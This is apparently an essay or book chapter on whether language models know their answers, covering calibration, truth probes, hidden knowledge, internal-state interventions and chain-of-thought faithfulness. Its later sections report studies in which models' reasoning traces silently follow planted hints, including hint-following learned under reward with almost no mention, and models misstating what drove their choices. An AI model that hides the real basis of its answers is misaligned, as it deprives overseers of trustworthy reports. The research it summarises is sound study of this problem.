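Critics of the "aha moment" point out that the model's tendency to correct itself came from people. The model was trained on enormous amounts of human text, including textbooks, forum discussions and probably the output of other language models. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Zichen Liu and colleagues supported this objection by showing that the model DeepSeek had started from already wrote passages of self-correction before any reward training. They also found that answers with these passages weren't reliably more accurate than answers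 without them.

This is strong evidence that the model didn't invent reflection, but another experiment suggests that reflection helps models improve. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues trained two small models of about the same size on a number puzzle, again rewarding them mainly for correct answers. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only about 30%. From the start, Qwen had more often checked its results and abandoned failed attempts. When the researchers first showed Llama examples of this behaviour, it improved about as much as Qwen, even if the final answers in the examples were wrong. Meaningless filler of the same length did not help.

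A model learns the habit of checking and backtracking from text, and the habit affects what else the model can learn. But if a model has read millions of passages in which people write "wait" and then correct themselves, its writing the same is hardly evidence that it has noticed a mistake. The student whose steps were compared with those of GPS gave better evidence of noticing one, and GPS itself never wrote anything like "wait".

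### Comparing language models with people

Recent studies have compared models with people more systematically. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses categories from the education researcher Alan Schoenfeld, who recorded students and mathematicians thinking aloud over problems and divided what they did into episodes such as reading, analysing, exploring, carrying out a plan and verifying. Li and colleagues gave 100 mathematics problems to 15 language models and had GPT-5 assign each of the models' 410,991 sentences to one of these categories, or to an extra one for stating the answer. GPT-5 agreed with human labels on 86% of about 7,000 sentences.

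Models trained to reason at length produced a more varied mixture of episodes than the others. The clearest comparison is between the two modes of a single model, Qwen-3-32B:

| Share of the text spent on | With extended reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| carrying out a plan | 37% | 66% |
| exploring | 12% | 1% |
| verifying | 11% | 3% |

Extended reasoning traces tend to begin with analysis, move on to calculation and end with checking. After exploring, the model more often paused to take stock or analyzed the problem afresh in correct solutions, and more often pressed on or stopped in wrong ones. Schoenfeld had found much the same among students, many of whom chose an approach within minutes and pursued it until their time ran out.

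This last similarity is interesting because it concerns what correlates with success, not just word choice. But Li and colleagues put every sentence into one of eight categories, seven of which came from studies of people. Such a scheme will describe any trace in human terms, and would hide anything a model does that no person does. They also compare the models with one another, not with human transcripts.

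Priyanka Kargupta and colleagues collected 54 recordings of people thinking aloud for *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025). They labelled these and more than 170,000 model traces using 28 elements of reasoning taken from cognitive science. The people did more abstracting and paid more attention to concepts, while the models tended more to work through possibilities one after another. The models became more rigid on loosely defined problems, where varied approaches tended to succeed. The human sample is small compared with the number of model traces, but the comparison could reveal differences between the models' reasoning and people's, and it found some.

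Another approach measures the length of a model's reasoning instead of interpreting the text. In *The Cost of Thinking Is Similar Between Large Reasoning Models and Humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues timed people solving seven kinds of problems, including arithmetic, logic and visual puzzles, and counted the tokens a reasoning model wrote on the same problems. Problems that took people longer also tended to need more tokens, both among problems of the same kind and across different kinds.

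Token counts can't reflect how well a model has learned to sound human, so they are a more independent measure than wording. But many different methods of solving a problem would produce a similar correlation with human effort. The factoring program needs twelve divisions for 1591 and four for 1589, which is 7 times 227, and a person with a pencil would also find 1589 easier. Wang's program paused when it had many substitutions to try. A correlation in effort shows that the same problems are demanding for both the program and people, but it leaves open how each solves them.

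*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), by Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, introduces a game that reveals more about players' methods. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds, with some buttons temporarily unavailable, and then has to say which one is biased. The researchers could calculate the best possible strategy exactly, and it wins 67.8% of games, compared with 25% for guessing.

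Forty-six people played 100 games each and won about 61%, roughly the same as the best language model. The study measured how well players gathered evidence separately from how well they used it. Several models with extended reasoning used their evidence at least as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at gathering it. Across eight models tested with and without extended reasoning, the reasoning reduced losses from poor use of evidence by 10.9 percentage points and losses from poor gathering by only 3.0.

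The researchers also report that one model used more tokens on decisions about which button to press than on the final decision, yet extended reasoning helped the button decisions less. So a long trace shows that a model has done more computation on a question, but that computation may not have gone into the part a person would handle well.

### What a resemblance is evidence of

A resemblance between a program's steps and a person's is evidence of a shared method only to the extent that the resemblance would be unlikely without one. Language models may word their steps as people do because they learned to write from people. The General Problem Solver (GPS) may have resembled people because its designers fitted it to transcripts of human problem solving. The strongest evidence therefore comes from programs that had no human examples to imitate.

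AlphaGo Zero, which the company DeepMind described in 2017, learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. It discovered many of the standard corner sequences that human players had worked out over centuries, and later abandoned some of them for others. Because it learned only from its own games, it could not have copied these sequences from people. But good players of any kind tend to find good moves, so the resemblance may be due more to the game itself than to any similarity in how AlphaGo Zero and human players think. Similarly, a program and a person who both factor 1591 by dividing it by each prime in turn will follow the same steps, because the method leaves them no choices.

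Similarities between a program's steps and a person's are more revealing when the task doesn't force them, as with the false start that GPS and the student shared. Differences are often more revealing still. The student corrected his own mistake, and the models were weak at gathering evidence in Guiomar and colleagues' game. Each of these differences ruled out a simple claim that the program was doing what people do.

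None of these comparisons settles whether a program knows its answer. Wang's program proved its theorems by steps that nobody would think of. If that meant it didn't know the theorems, then a person who applied the same method with a pencil wouldn't know them either. MYCIN followed rules that came directly from doctors, but it had no access to the reasons for them. A reader can check a human-looking trace for validity, and a reader who finds the steps sound can come to know the answer from them, whether or not the program knew it.

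## Experiments on what language models hold inside and what they say

A language model might give a correct answer by luck, when nothing inside it marks that answer as better than the alternatives. It might also write a wrong answer even though the network contains the right one. Researchers could not detect either case by comparing the model's written steps with a person's. But they can record every number in a network as it runs, which Newell and Simon could not do with their student.

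### Asking a model how sure it is

The early experiments relied on models' outputs. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models propose answers and then judge whether those answers were true. They used the probability a model gave to the word "True" as a measure of its confidence. On suitably worded multiple-choice questions, large models were well calibrated, meaning that answers they gave an 80% probability were correct about 80% of the time. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would get a question right before proposing any answer. The models did this well, though their probabilities were less reliable on new kinds of questions.

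Calibration alone doesn't show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives its confidence as 60% is perfectly calibrated. A model's confidence is informative only if it tends to be higher when the model is right.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three ways in which researchers measure confidence. Their example is the claim that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*:

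- Researchers ask the model how confident it is, and it writes "75%".
- They ask who directed the film 100 times. If the model writes "David Fincher" 95 times, they put its confidence at about 95%.
- They ask whether the claim is true or false, and read off the probability the model assigns to "True".

Keeling and Street argue that researchers mostly mean such figures literally, as degrees of confidence that the model has. They find it plausible that models have such states, but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that even if models have them, all three methods might measure something else, in which case the figures would generally be false.

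This could happen through imitation. A model trained on the writing of both confident and hesitant people might write "75%" because one of them would. Stephanie Lin and colleagues, whom Keeling and Street quote, pointed out that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person.

Models seem to learn some of what they say about belief as a fact about language. The British philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves may be true. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Assertion and Belief* that twelve models mostly recognised the oddity. But the models' judgments about what a speaker must believe did not match what they themselves would say in the speaker's position. Their reasoning traces suggest that they recalled Moore's paradox and applied a rule.

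### Reading truth from a network's activity

Other researchers used probes to look for signs of truth inside the network. Probes are small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity.

To train a probe for truth, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, and feed each one to the model. A model processes text in a series of stages called layers. At one layer, the researchers record the model's internal state, which is a list of thousands of numbers. The probe receives these numbers but not the words. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, along with a constant, to get a score s. It then converts the score into a probability that the statement is true:

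p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose the state had only two numbers, 3 and 1 for "Paris is the capital of France" and 1 and 3 for "Lyon is the capital of France". If the probe's weights were 1 and −1 and its constant were zero, the scores would be 2 and −2, giving probabilities of about 88% and 12%. Training adjusts the probe's weights until true statements get high probabilities and false ones get low probabilities, without changing the language model. The researchers then test the probe on statements they left out of training.

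In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported high accuracy with probes trained on statements labelled true or false. Collin Burns and colleagues had found a method that needed no labels in 2022. They gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and searched for a score that assigned the two versions probabilities adding up to about one, with one of them close to zero. A measure of truth should behave like this because exactly one answer is right.

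Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* how both methods failed in their earlier tests. They noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's data included sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would give. Training the probes on other negated sentences didn't fix this. Burns's method also failed on negated sentences.

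The probes had apparently learned something that coincided with truth in the original data. Many properties do, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most Westerners. Requiring the probabilities of an answer and its opposite to add up to one does not exclude such properties either. A probe that tracked what would be true in an imaginary world where Lyon was the French capital would meet that requirement perfectly.

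### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four conditions for calling an internal state a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the probe's readings should mostly be true on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the readings should be logically consistent, should stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and should extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
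- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model should use the state in producing its output.

A model could hold reasonable but false beliefs because its training text misled it. Herrmann and Levinstein see some philosophical appeal in requiring beliefs to be reasonable rather than true, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on most of the internet. They also want beliefs to help explain why models succeed, and true beliefs do that better than reasonable ones. Once a method for detecting beliefs works on settled facts, researchers could use it to look for false beliefs.

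They reject Shanahan's argument that a bare model knows nothing because it only predicts sequences. They point out that natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, yet people track the truth because it helps them leave descendants. A model might likewise track the truth because this helps it predict text.

None of the four conditions requires a model to have a reason for what it believes, so a state could meet all of them and be a true belief without being knowledge.

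### Answers that models rank first but never give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, wanted to measure what a model holds and what it expresses on the same scale. They define knowing the answer to a question as ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Let S(q, a) be a score, taken from the model, for how likely answer a is to be the right answer to question q. Then:

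K = the share of pairs, each made up of a correct and an incorrect answer, in which the correct answer has the higher S

A model with perfect knowledge has K = 1, while ranking at random would give about 0.5. This definition covers every plausible answer to a question, whereas an ordinary quiz scores only the answer the model gives.

K depends on which score is used. Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the probabilities the model assigns to words, and internal if it can also use the network's internal state. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score ranks answers clearly better than every external score does.

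The researchers tested three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, makers, authors and record labels. They had each model answer every question 1,000 times, used another language model to judge which answers were correct, and added the correct answer from their records if the model had never given it. The external scores were the model's probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and its probability of saying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a probe trained on about 2,000 other questions. As with the cryptographers' extractor, the probe must not already contain the answers it is supposed to find.

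The probe did better than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best external score's. For example, if the external score ranked 50% of pairs correctly, a K 40% higher would mean the probe ranked 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Gekhman and colleagues could test only three external scores, and the probe had the advantage of training on the same kinds of questions, so some of the gap may come from their choice of scores.

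For about 9% of questions, their probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never gave that answer in 1,000 attempts. They compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. We would ordinarily say that someone who can't recall a name but reliably picks it from a list knows the name.

One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are Gemma's scores for each answer:

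| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0% | 98.0% | 46.5% |
| Volvo | yes | 1.2% | 92.6% | 8.0% |
| BMW Group | no | 0.1% | 98.0% | 6.5% |
| BMW engines | no | about 0% | 24.5% | 2.8% |
| BMW | no | 76.1% | 94.1% | 2.4% |
| Stellantis | no | about 0% | about 0% | 0.2% |

There are eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The probability of writing the answer ranks three pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight. By the definition, Gemma has perfect hidden knowledge of who made the bus.

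Gemma's internal state looks less like a belief when judged by Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. The probe ranks the answers accurately, but it puts "Volvo" barely ahead of "BMW Group" and rates even "Volvo Buses" as more likely wrong than right. Coherence is poor because the two correct answers name the same maker but don't get similar scores. The experiment didn't test uniformity, which would require the same probe to work on subjects very different from spouses and manufacturers. The state does worst on use, since Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" and its most likely answer by far was "BMW". It would be fairer to say that the network contains information favouring the right answer than that the model believes it.

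The number of wrong answers also matters. There are only four here, so a random ranking would put both correct answers at the top one time in fifteen. Luck would not be a plausible explanation if there were hundreds. The average gap is more reliable because it counts pairs, and a random ranking gets about half of the pairs right however many answers there are.

The table also supports Keeling and Street's worry. Gemma's confidence in "Volvo Buses" is close to zero if we go by what it writes, and 98% if we go by the word "True". The second method also gives both "BMW" and "Volvo" more than 90%, although they can't both have made the bus. At most one of these methods measures Gemma's confidence, and possibly neither does.

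The study also found signs that models sometimes give correct answers that they do not hold internally. On average, at least one of the 1,000 attempts was correct for 44% of the questions, but choosing the answer with the highest probe score gave a correct answer for only 24%. That leaves 20% of questions for which the model produced a correct answer but the probe's reading of its internal state did not rank that answer first. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of these answers were guesses.

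### Whether the model or the experimenter has the information

A successful probe might show only that a language model's internal state contains some information, not that the model knows it. A forester can read a tree's age from its rings, but nobody would say that the tree knows how old it is. The number 1591 determines its factors, so a sufficiently powerful probe could compute 37 and 43 from any state that stored the number, even if the model had never factored anything.

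Using a simple probe partly answers this objection. A probe that only computes a weighted sum can't factor a large number, so if it can read the factors from a network's state, the network must have done most of the factoring. Gekhman and colleagues used a probe of this kind. But a network could compute something and never use it, and then the result would still be useful only to the experimenter.

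*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) notes that a probe can recover information that a model encodes but doesn't use. The researchers instead looked for internal states that affect what a model is disposed to say. Anthropic's summary of this research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares these states to the small part of our mental activity that we can describe and use in deliberate reasoning, unlike the processes that adjust our posture.

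Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from the fact that a small change to the state at one layer changes the state at the last layer, from which the model calculates the probabilities of words. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues averaged these effects over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂(final state) / ∂(state at this layer)

To read a state, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's own last step, which turns a final state into probabilities for words. This produces a ranked list of words that such a state tends, on average, to make the model say, either immediately or later. The averaging filters out effects specific to one text.

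The lens revealed answers inside the model that it did not report. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on working out 3² − 2, then copied out "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" and wrote nothing else. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine", the value of 3², in the middle layers and "seven", the final answer, in later ones.

### Changing the state and watching the answer

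Changing a state is a stronger test of whether a model uses it. The researchers gave Sonnet the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Sonnet completed it with "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although that word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then measured how strongly the state pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant" and swapped the two values, leaving everything else unchanged. Sonnet's answer changed to "6".

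This is close to McCain's test for basing, in which changing the reason changes the belief. It also helps rule out accidental causes such as Plantinga's spilled tea, because the new answer was correct for the new animal. If Plantinga's tea drinker had seen someone other than Sylvia, he might still have dropped his tea and come to believe that his leg hurt.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the "spider" pattern simply contained part of the answer "8". They compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers directly. Swapping the concepts took effect earlier in the network, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs.

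Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the exchange produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and in the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In another test, the researchers exchanged one concept for another in prompts that asked for different things. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. The exchange worked in 76 of 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, so we learn less from the method about how models hold facts such as that 1591 is 37 times 43.

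The researchers also tested whether the model uses the information a probe detects. For 90 questions, they built a probe for the unspoken step without using the lens, then split the pattern it detected into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder. The part expressed in words accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation in the pattern, but swapping that part alone changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from altering the part expressed in words. Most of what this probe could detect therefore had little influence on the answer, which is a good reason not to assume that a model uses everything that can be extracted from it.

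In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that changing models' internal states along a direction associated with truth could make the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is evidence that the models meet Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, and a probe's accuracy can't provide such evidence.

These results partly answer Keeling and Street. They show that models have internal states that produce their answers, and that researchers can identify some of these states without relying on a model's reports about itself. But identifying a state that represents "spider" doesn't measure how confident the model is that the animal is a spider. To show that a figure such as 75% measures real confidence, researchers would have to find a state that varies by degrees, change it, and see the model's reports and other behaviour change to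 match.

The lens can only identify concepts that match a single word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, and people can't make sense of some of its readings. It also produces a list of words without showing how they fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from the thought that a spider has eight legs or the thought that eight spiders have legs. Knowing that something is true involves a whole statement, so the list alone doesn't establish what the model knows. Anthropic did this research on its own models, and other groups will need to repeat it.

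### Information that a model uses without reporting it

Information can also guide a model's behaviour without being in a form the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet passages broken into lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue them. Sonnet broke its new lines at about the right place, so it must have had some measure of their length, but the lens showed no numbers. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not change where the lines ended.

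When they asked how many characters a line contained, Sonnet answered "46", and number words appeared in the lens. The same swap now changed the answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S", as it should for a number in the sixties. Asking the question therefore seems to put the information into a form that the model can report and reason with.

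It is hard to say whether Sonnet knew the length of the line before anyone asked. It used the length and could give it on request, which is enough for us to say that a person knows a phone number they aren't thinking about. But a typist who stops near the margin by habit may not know how many characters the line has until she counts them, and Sonnet may have been in the same position. Reliabilists could count the typist's sense of where to stop as a kind of knowledge. On Brandom's view, she would not know the number until she could draw conclusions from it.

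In a similar experiment, researchers gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and asked it to name a famous author who wrote in the same language. It named Gabriel García Márquez. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model, it named Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. A model's report about what it is doing can therefore change even when its behavior doesn't.

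Models can also misreport what determined their choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked four models, each with and without extended reasoning, to choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and patient adherence. The models also had to name the quality that mattered most to their choice. From hundreds of these choices, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight each model gave each quality. On new problems, these weights predicted about 80% of the models' choices, but the models named the quality that was decisive according to the weights only 61% of the time.

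With four qualities to choose from, 61% is well above guessing. The models also almost never named a plainly irrelevant quality, such as the symmetry of the drug's packaging. Some mismatches may come from errors in the estimated weights, which Freedman and Toni don't treat as a full account of what drove a choice. But the models' choices followed a stable pattern that their explanations only partly described.

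Freedman and Toni call this pattern "superficial belief", drawing on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that what someone believes depends on stable patterns in their behaviour and dispositions. This view offers another reply to Keeling and Street. If confidence is such a pattern, there is no hidden confidence for measurements of behaviour to miss, although the measurements can still be inaccurate. Block would object that a lookup table could show the same pattern. Even on Schwitzgebel's view, asking a model what mattered most to its choice gives only part of the evidence, because its answer can conflict with its choices.

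## Experiments on whether a written trace produced the answer

The models in Freedman and Toni's experiment gave their reasons after choosing, so the reasons could not have affected the choice. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and can affect it. Many experiments have tested whether it does, and whether the answer depends on what the written steps mean.

### Planting an influence

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early test, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, and rearranged the options in the examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. One question was whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence about sport. Normally the model wrote that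 shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football, and answered "plausible". After examples in which the answer was always (A), it wrote that "the eighteen" probably referred to American football or golf, and chose (A), "implausible". The researchers read 426 explanations of answers that followed a planted bias like this one, and only one mentioned the bias.

Under McCain's test for basing, a belief is based on a reason if changing the reason changes the belief. By that test, these answers were based partly on the pattern of (A)s. This kind of experiment can't show whether the remark about golf also helped produce the answer or whether the model wrote it to fit an answer that the pattern had already determined.

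In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the test on models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average, so lack of space doesn't explain the omission. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. In most of these settings, the models learned to follow the hint almost every time, but fewer than 2% of their traces mentioned it.

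*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used a similar design on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each hint, which always pointed to a wrong option. Five of the hints added text to the question, and with these the answer moved to the hinted option 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified 70% of the traces as relying on the hint, ranging from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Traces acknowledged a hint least often (36%) when it was a claim that the model had picked that option in an earlier conversation, and most often (79%) when it came from a stolen answer key.

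DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in this study, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge applied a broader standard, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. The choice of judge matters. For the hint about a professor, a method that first searched the traces for keywords counted 97% as acknowledging it, whereas Claude counted 54%. A trace can mention the professor without acknowledging the hint's influence, for instance when the model writes that it reached the answer independently. Some answers would have changed with any rewording of the question, so in those cases the hint had no influence to report. The percentages are therefore rough, but omissions appeared in every model.

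People who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, about 88% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 29% of the answers written for the user did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace can omit a hint without misreporting anything. A few sentences can't describe everything that happened in a large network.

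They tested whether traces that never mention a hint nevertheless carry its influence. Let p(prompt, trace) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading a certain prompt and a certain trace. For each question, they had one trace written without the hint and another written with it, and they combined the traces with both versions of the prompt:

direct effect = p(hint, trace without hint) − p(no hint, trace without hint)

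indirect effect = p(no hint, trace with hint) − p(no hint, trace without hint)

"Trace with hint" here means a trace that the model wrote after seeing the hint but that doesn't mention the hint. If such a trace had no effect on the answer, giving it to a model that hadn't seen the hint would change nothing, and the indirect effect would be zero. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models tested, on all three sets of questions, and was sometimes larger than the direct effect. The results varied with other hints and models. For example, when the hint was an answer key hidden in the formatting, Qwen-3-32B wrote traces that made the hinted answer less likely.

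An answer can therefore rest partly on a trace that the hint has shaped without being mentioned. Similarly, a juror who hears a rumour about the defendant might find the official evidence more convincing than she otherwise would. If she explains her verdict by citing that evidence, she names something that did influence her but leaves out the rumour that made it more convincing. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a way to locate such an effect by restarting the model from different points in its trace and seeing which sentences shift the answer.

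Zaman and Srivastava also had models answer each question 128 times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it came close to 90% for Google's Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. With the other hints, sampling more traces barely raised this chance. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise for the professor hint as a sign that individual traces were incomplete rather than false, but a mention in one trace doesn't make the others better reports. Their automatic judge was also poor at recognising mentions, although two of their other tests gave the same results when they kept only traces with none of the hint's words.

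Omitting a hint doesn't by itself prove that the rest of the trace is false. But someone who wants to know what the answer was based on needs to know about the hint, because the model would have answered differently without it.

### Cutting and altering the trace

Other researchers keep the question the same and change the trace. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's traces short after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. The trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Without a trace, the model correctly answered 96% of the easiest science questions and 28% of the algebra problems. Writing a trace raised the algebra score to 43%.

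The researchers also inserted mistakes into the trace and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 20% of 30% and got 6%, which wasn't one of the options, so it settled on 4.67%, although the correct 7.2% was slightly closer. This is better evidence that the model based its answer on the trace than a changed answer alone would be, because the model's next step followed from what the altered sentence meant.

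Two other changes tested whether the text helped in some hidden way. Replacing the trace with rows of dots gave the model the same room for computation but did not improve accuracy. Having another model reword the trace left accuracy about the same, so the original wording probably did not carry hidden information.

Larger models relied less on their traces. On seven of the eight sets of questions, writing a trace changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of a model with 175 billion. When models added between 2 and 16 numbers, writing out the steps changed their answers more often on longer sums. A model seems to depend on its written steps when the question is too hard for it to answer without them.

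These models are several years old, but Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, found a similar pattern in newer ones. They stopped each trace after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how the answer changed from before the first sentence to after the last. The following table gives the share of questions for which it never changed:

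| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B (high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which tool to use | 98% | 87% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 59% | 56% |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 75% |
| Problems with a numerical answer | 19% | 10% |

When the answer did change, it usually settled well before the end of the trace. On average across the tasks, Qwen3-4B wrote about 760 tokens after its last change of answer. On three much harder sets of questions, answers changed more often, but models still wrote between 32% and 67% of the trace after the last change. The researchers trained a probe to predict when the answer had settled. Stopping Qwen3-4B at that point saved about 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

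The written reasons, then, hardly ever affected the choice of tool. Text that comes after the last change of answer may still matter, though. Someone who guesses that 1591 is 37 times 43 and then multiplies the two numbers keeps her answer, but she would have given it up if the multiplication had come out wrong. Cutting off the check can't reveal this, but inserting a mistake in it might. Removing a reason can also fail to show its influence when another reason is sufficient by itself. If a person believes a theorem because she has read two proofs, taking away either one leaves her belief in place, even though she may well hold it because of both.

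*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that corrupts one step in the reasoning trace, removes the steps after it, and examines the model's internal states as well as its answer.

### Checking the trace as an argument

A trace that produced the answer may still be a bad argument for it. This is hard to measure in ordinary prose, so Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used computer-generated school problems for which a program knows every quantity and how it depends on the others. One of them, reworded slightly, goes like this:

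- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut).
- The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee.
- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- How many organs does a salt marsh contain?

This calculation keeps the numbers small by replacing every result with its remainder after dividing by 23. The walruses don't affect the answer. A marsh has 21 manatees, so each manatee has 21 salivary glands. Each also has 18 ilea, which makes 39 organs per manatee, and 39 becomes 16. Multiplying 16 by the 21 manatees gives 336, which becomes 14.

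The checking program confirms that each step uses the right quantities, that the trace has already introduced them, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the last line is about the quantity in the question. For example, a trace might add the number of manatees in the marsh to the number of ilea when it should add the number of salivary glands. There are 21 manatees and 21 salivary glands, so the answer is still 14, but the program rejects the trace.

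The researchers trained a small model, about the size of one from 2019, entirely on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several levels of difficulty:

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Right answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |

The bottom row is a share of the right answers, not of all the problems. On problems like those it trained on, the model almost never gave a right answer with a bad derivation, but on the hardest problems it did so 750 times. In 352 of these cases the program couldn't parse the trace, and some of those traces may have contained sound reasoning in the wrong format. In 384 of the cases, a reader could have found the fault only by comparing the trace with the problem. Almost all of these 384 traces used the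 wrong quantity at some step.

Luck accounts for some of these right answers, but probably not all of them. On the hardest problems, 2,470 attempts lacked a right answer, a valid trace, or both, and 750 of them (30%) had a right answer with an invalid trace. A program that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time, because anything multiplied by zero is zero.

The model may have based one of these answers on the trace, which is a bad argument, and would then be in much the same position as Smith with his ten coins. Or it may have based the answer on a better calculation inside the network instead. Puduppully and colleagues don't claim to know which, since they measured whether the traces were valid, not whether they were faithful.

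They also questioned an apparent sign of planning. Earlier researchers had noticed that models trained on these problems calculate only the quantities they need, as if they had planned first. But the training questions were always about the last quantity in the chain. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about an earlier one, such as the number of salivary glands, the model sometimes carried on towards the total number of organs in the marsh. Among correct answers to problems with 20 operations, the share whose traces included unnecessary quantities rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. That share is still small, but nearly all the unnecessary quantities were steps towards the original total.

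### Training on wrong traces

If a trace helps because it works out the answer, training a model on traces for the wrong problems ought to ruin it. Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tried this in *Beyond Semantics*, using mazes and records of the A\* search algorithm. They trained one model on mazes with the correct path and no trace, another with the correct trace as well, and a third with the correct path but a trace that belonged to a different maze. On 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, the results were:

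| Training | Correct paths | Valid traces among them |
|---|---|---|
| paths only | 10.0% | none written |
| correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% |

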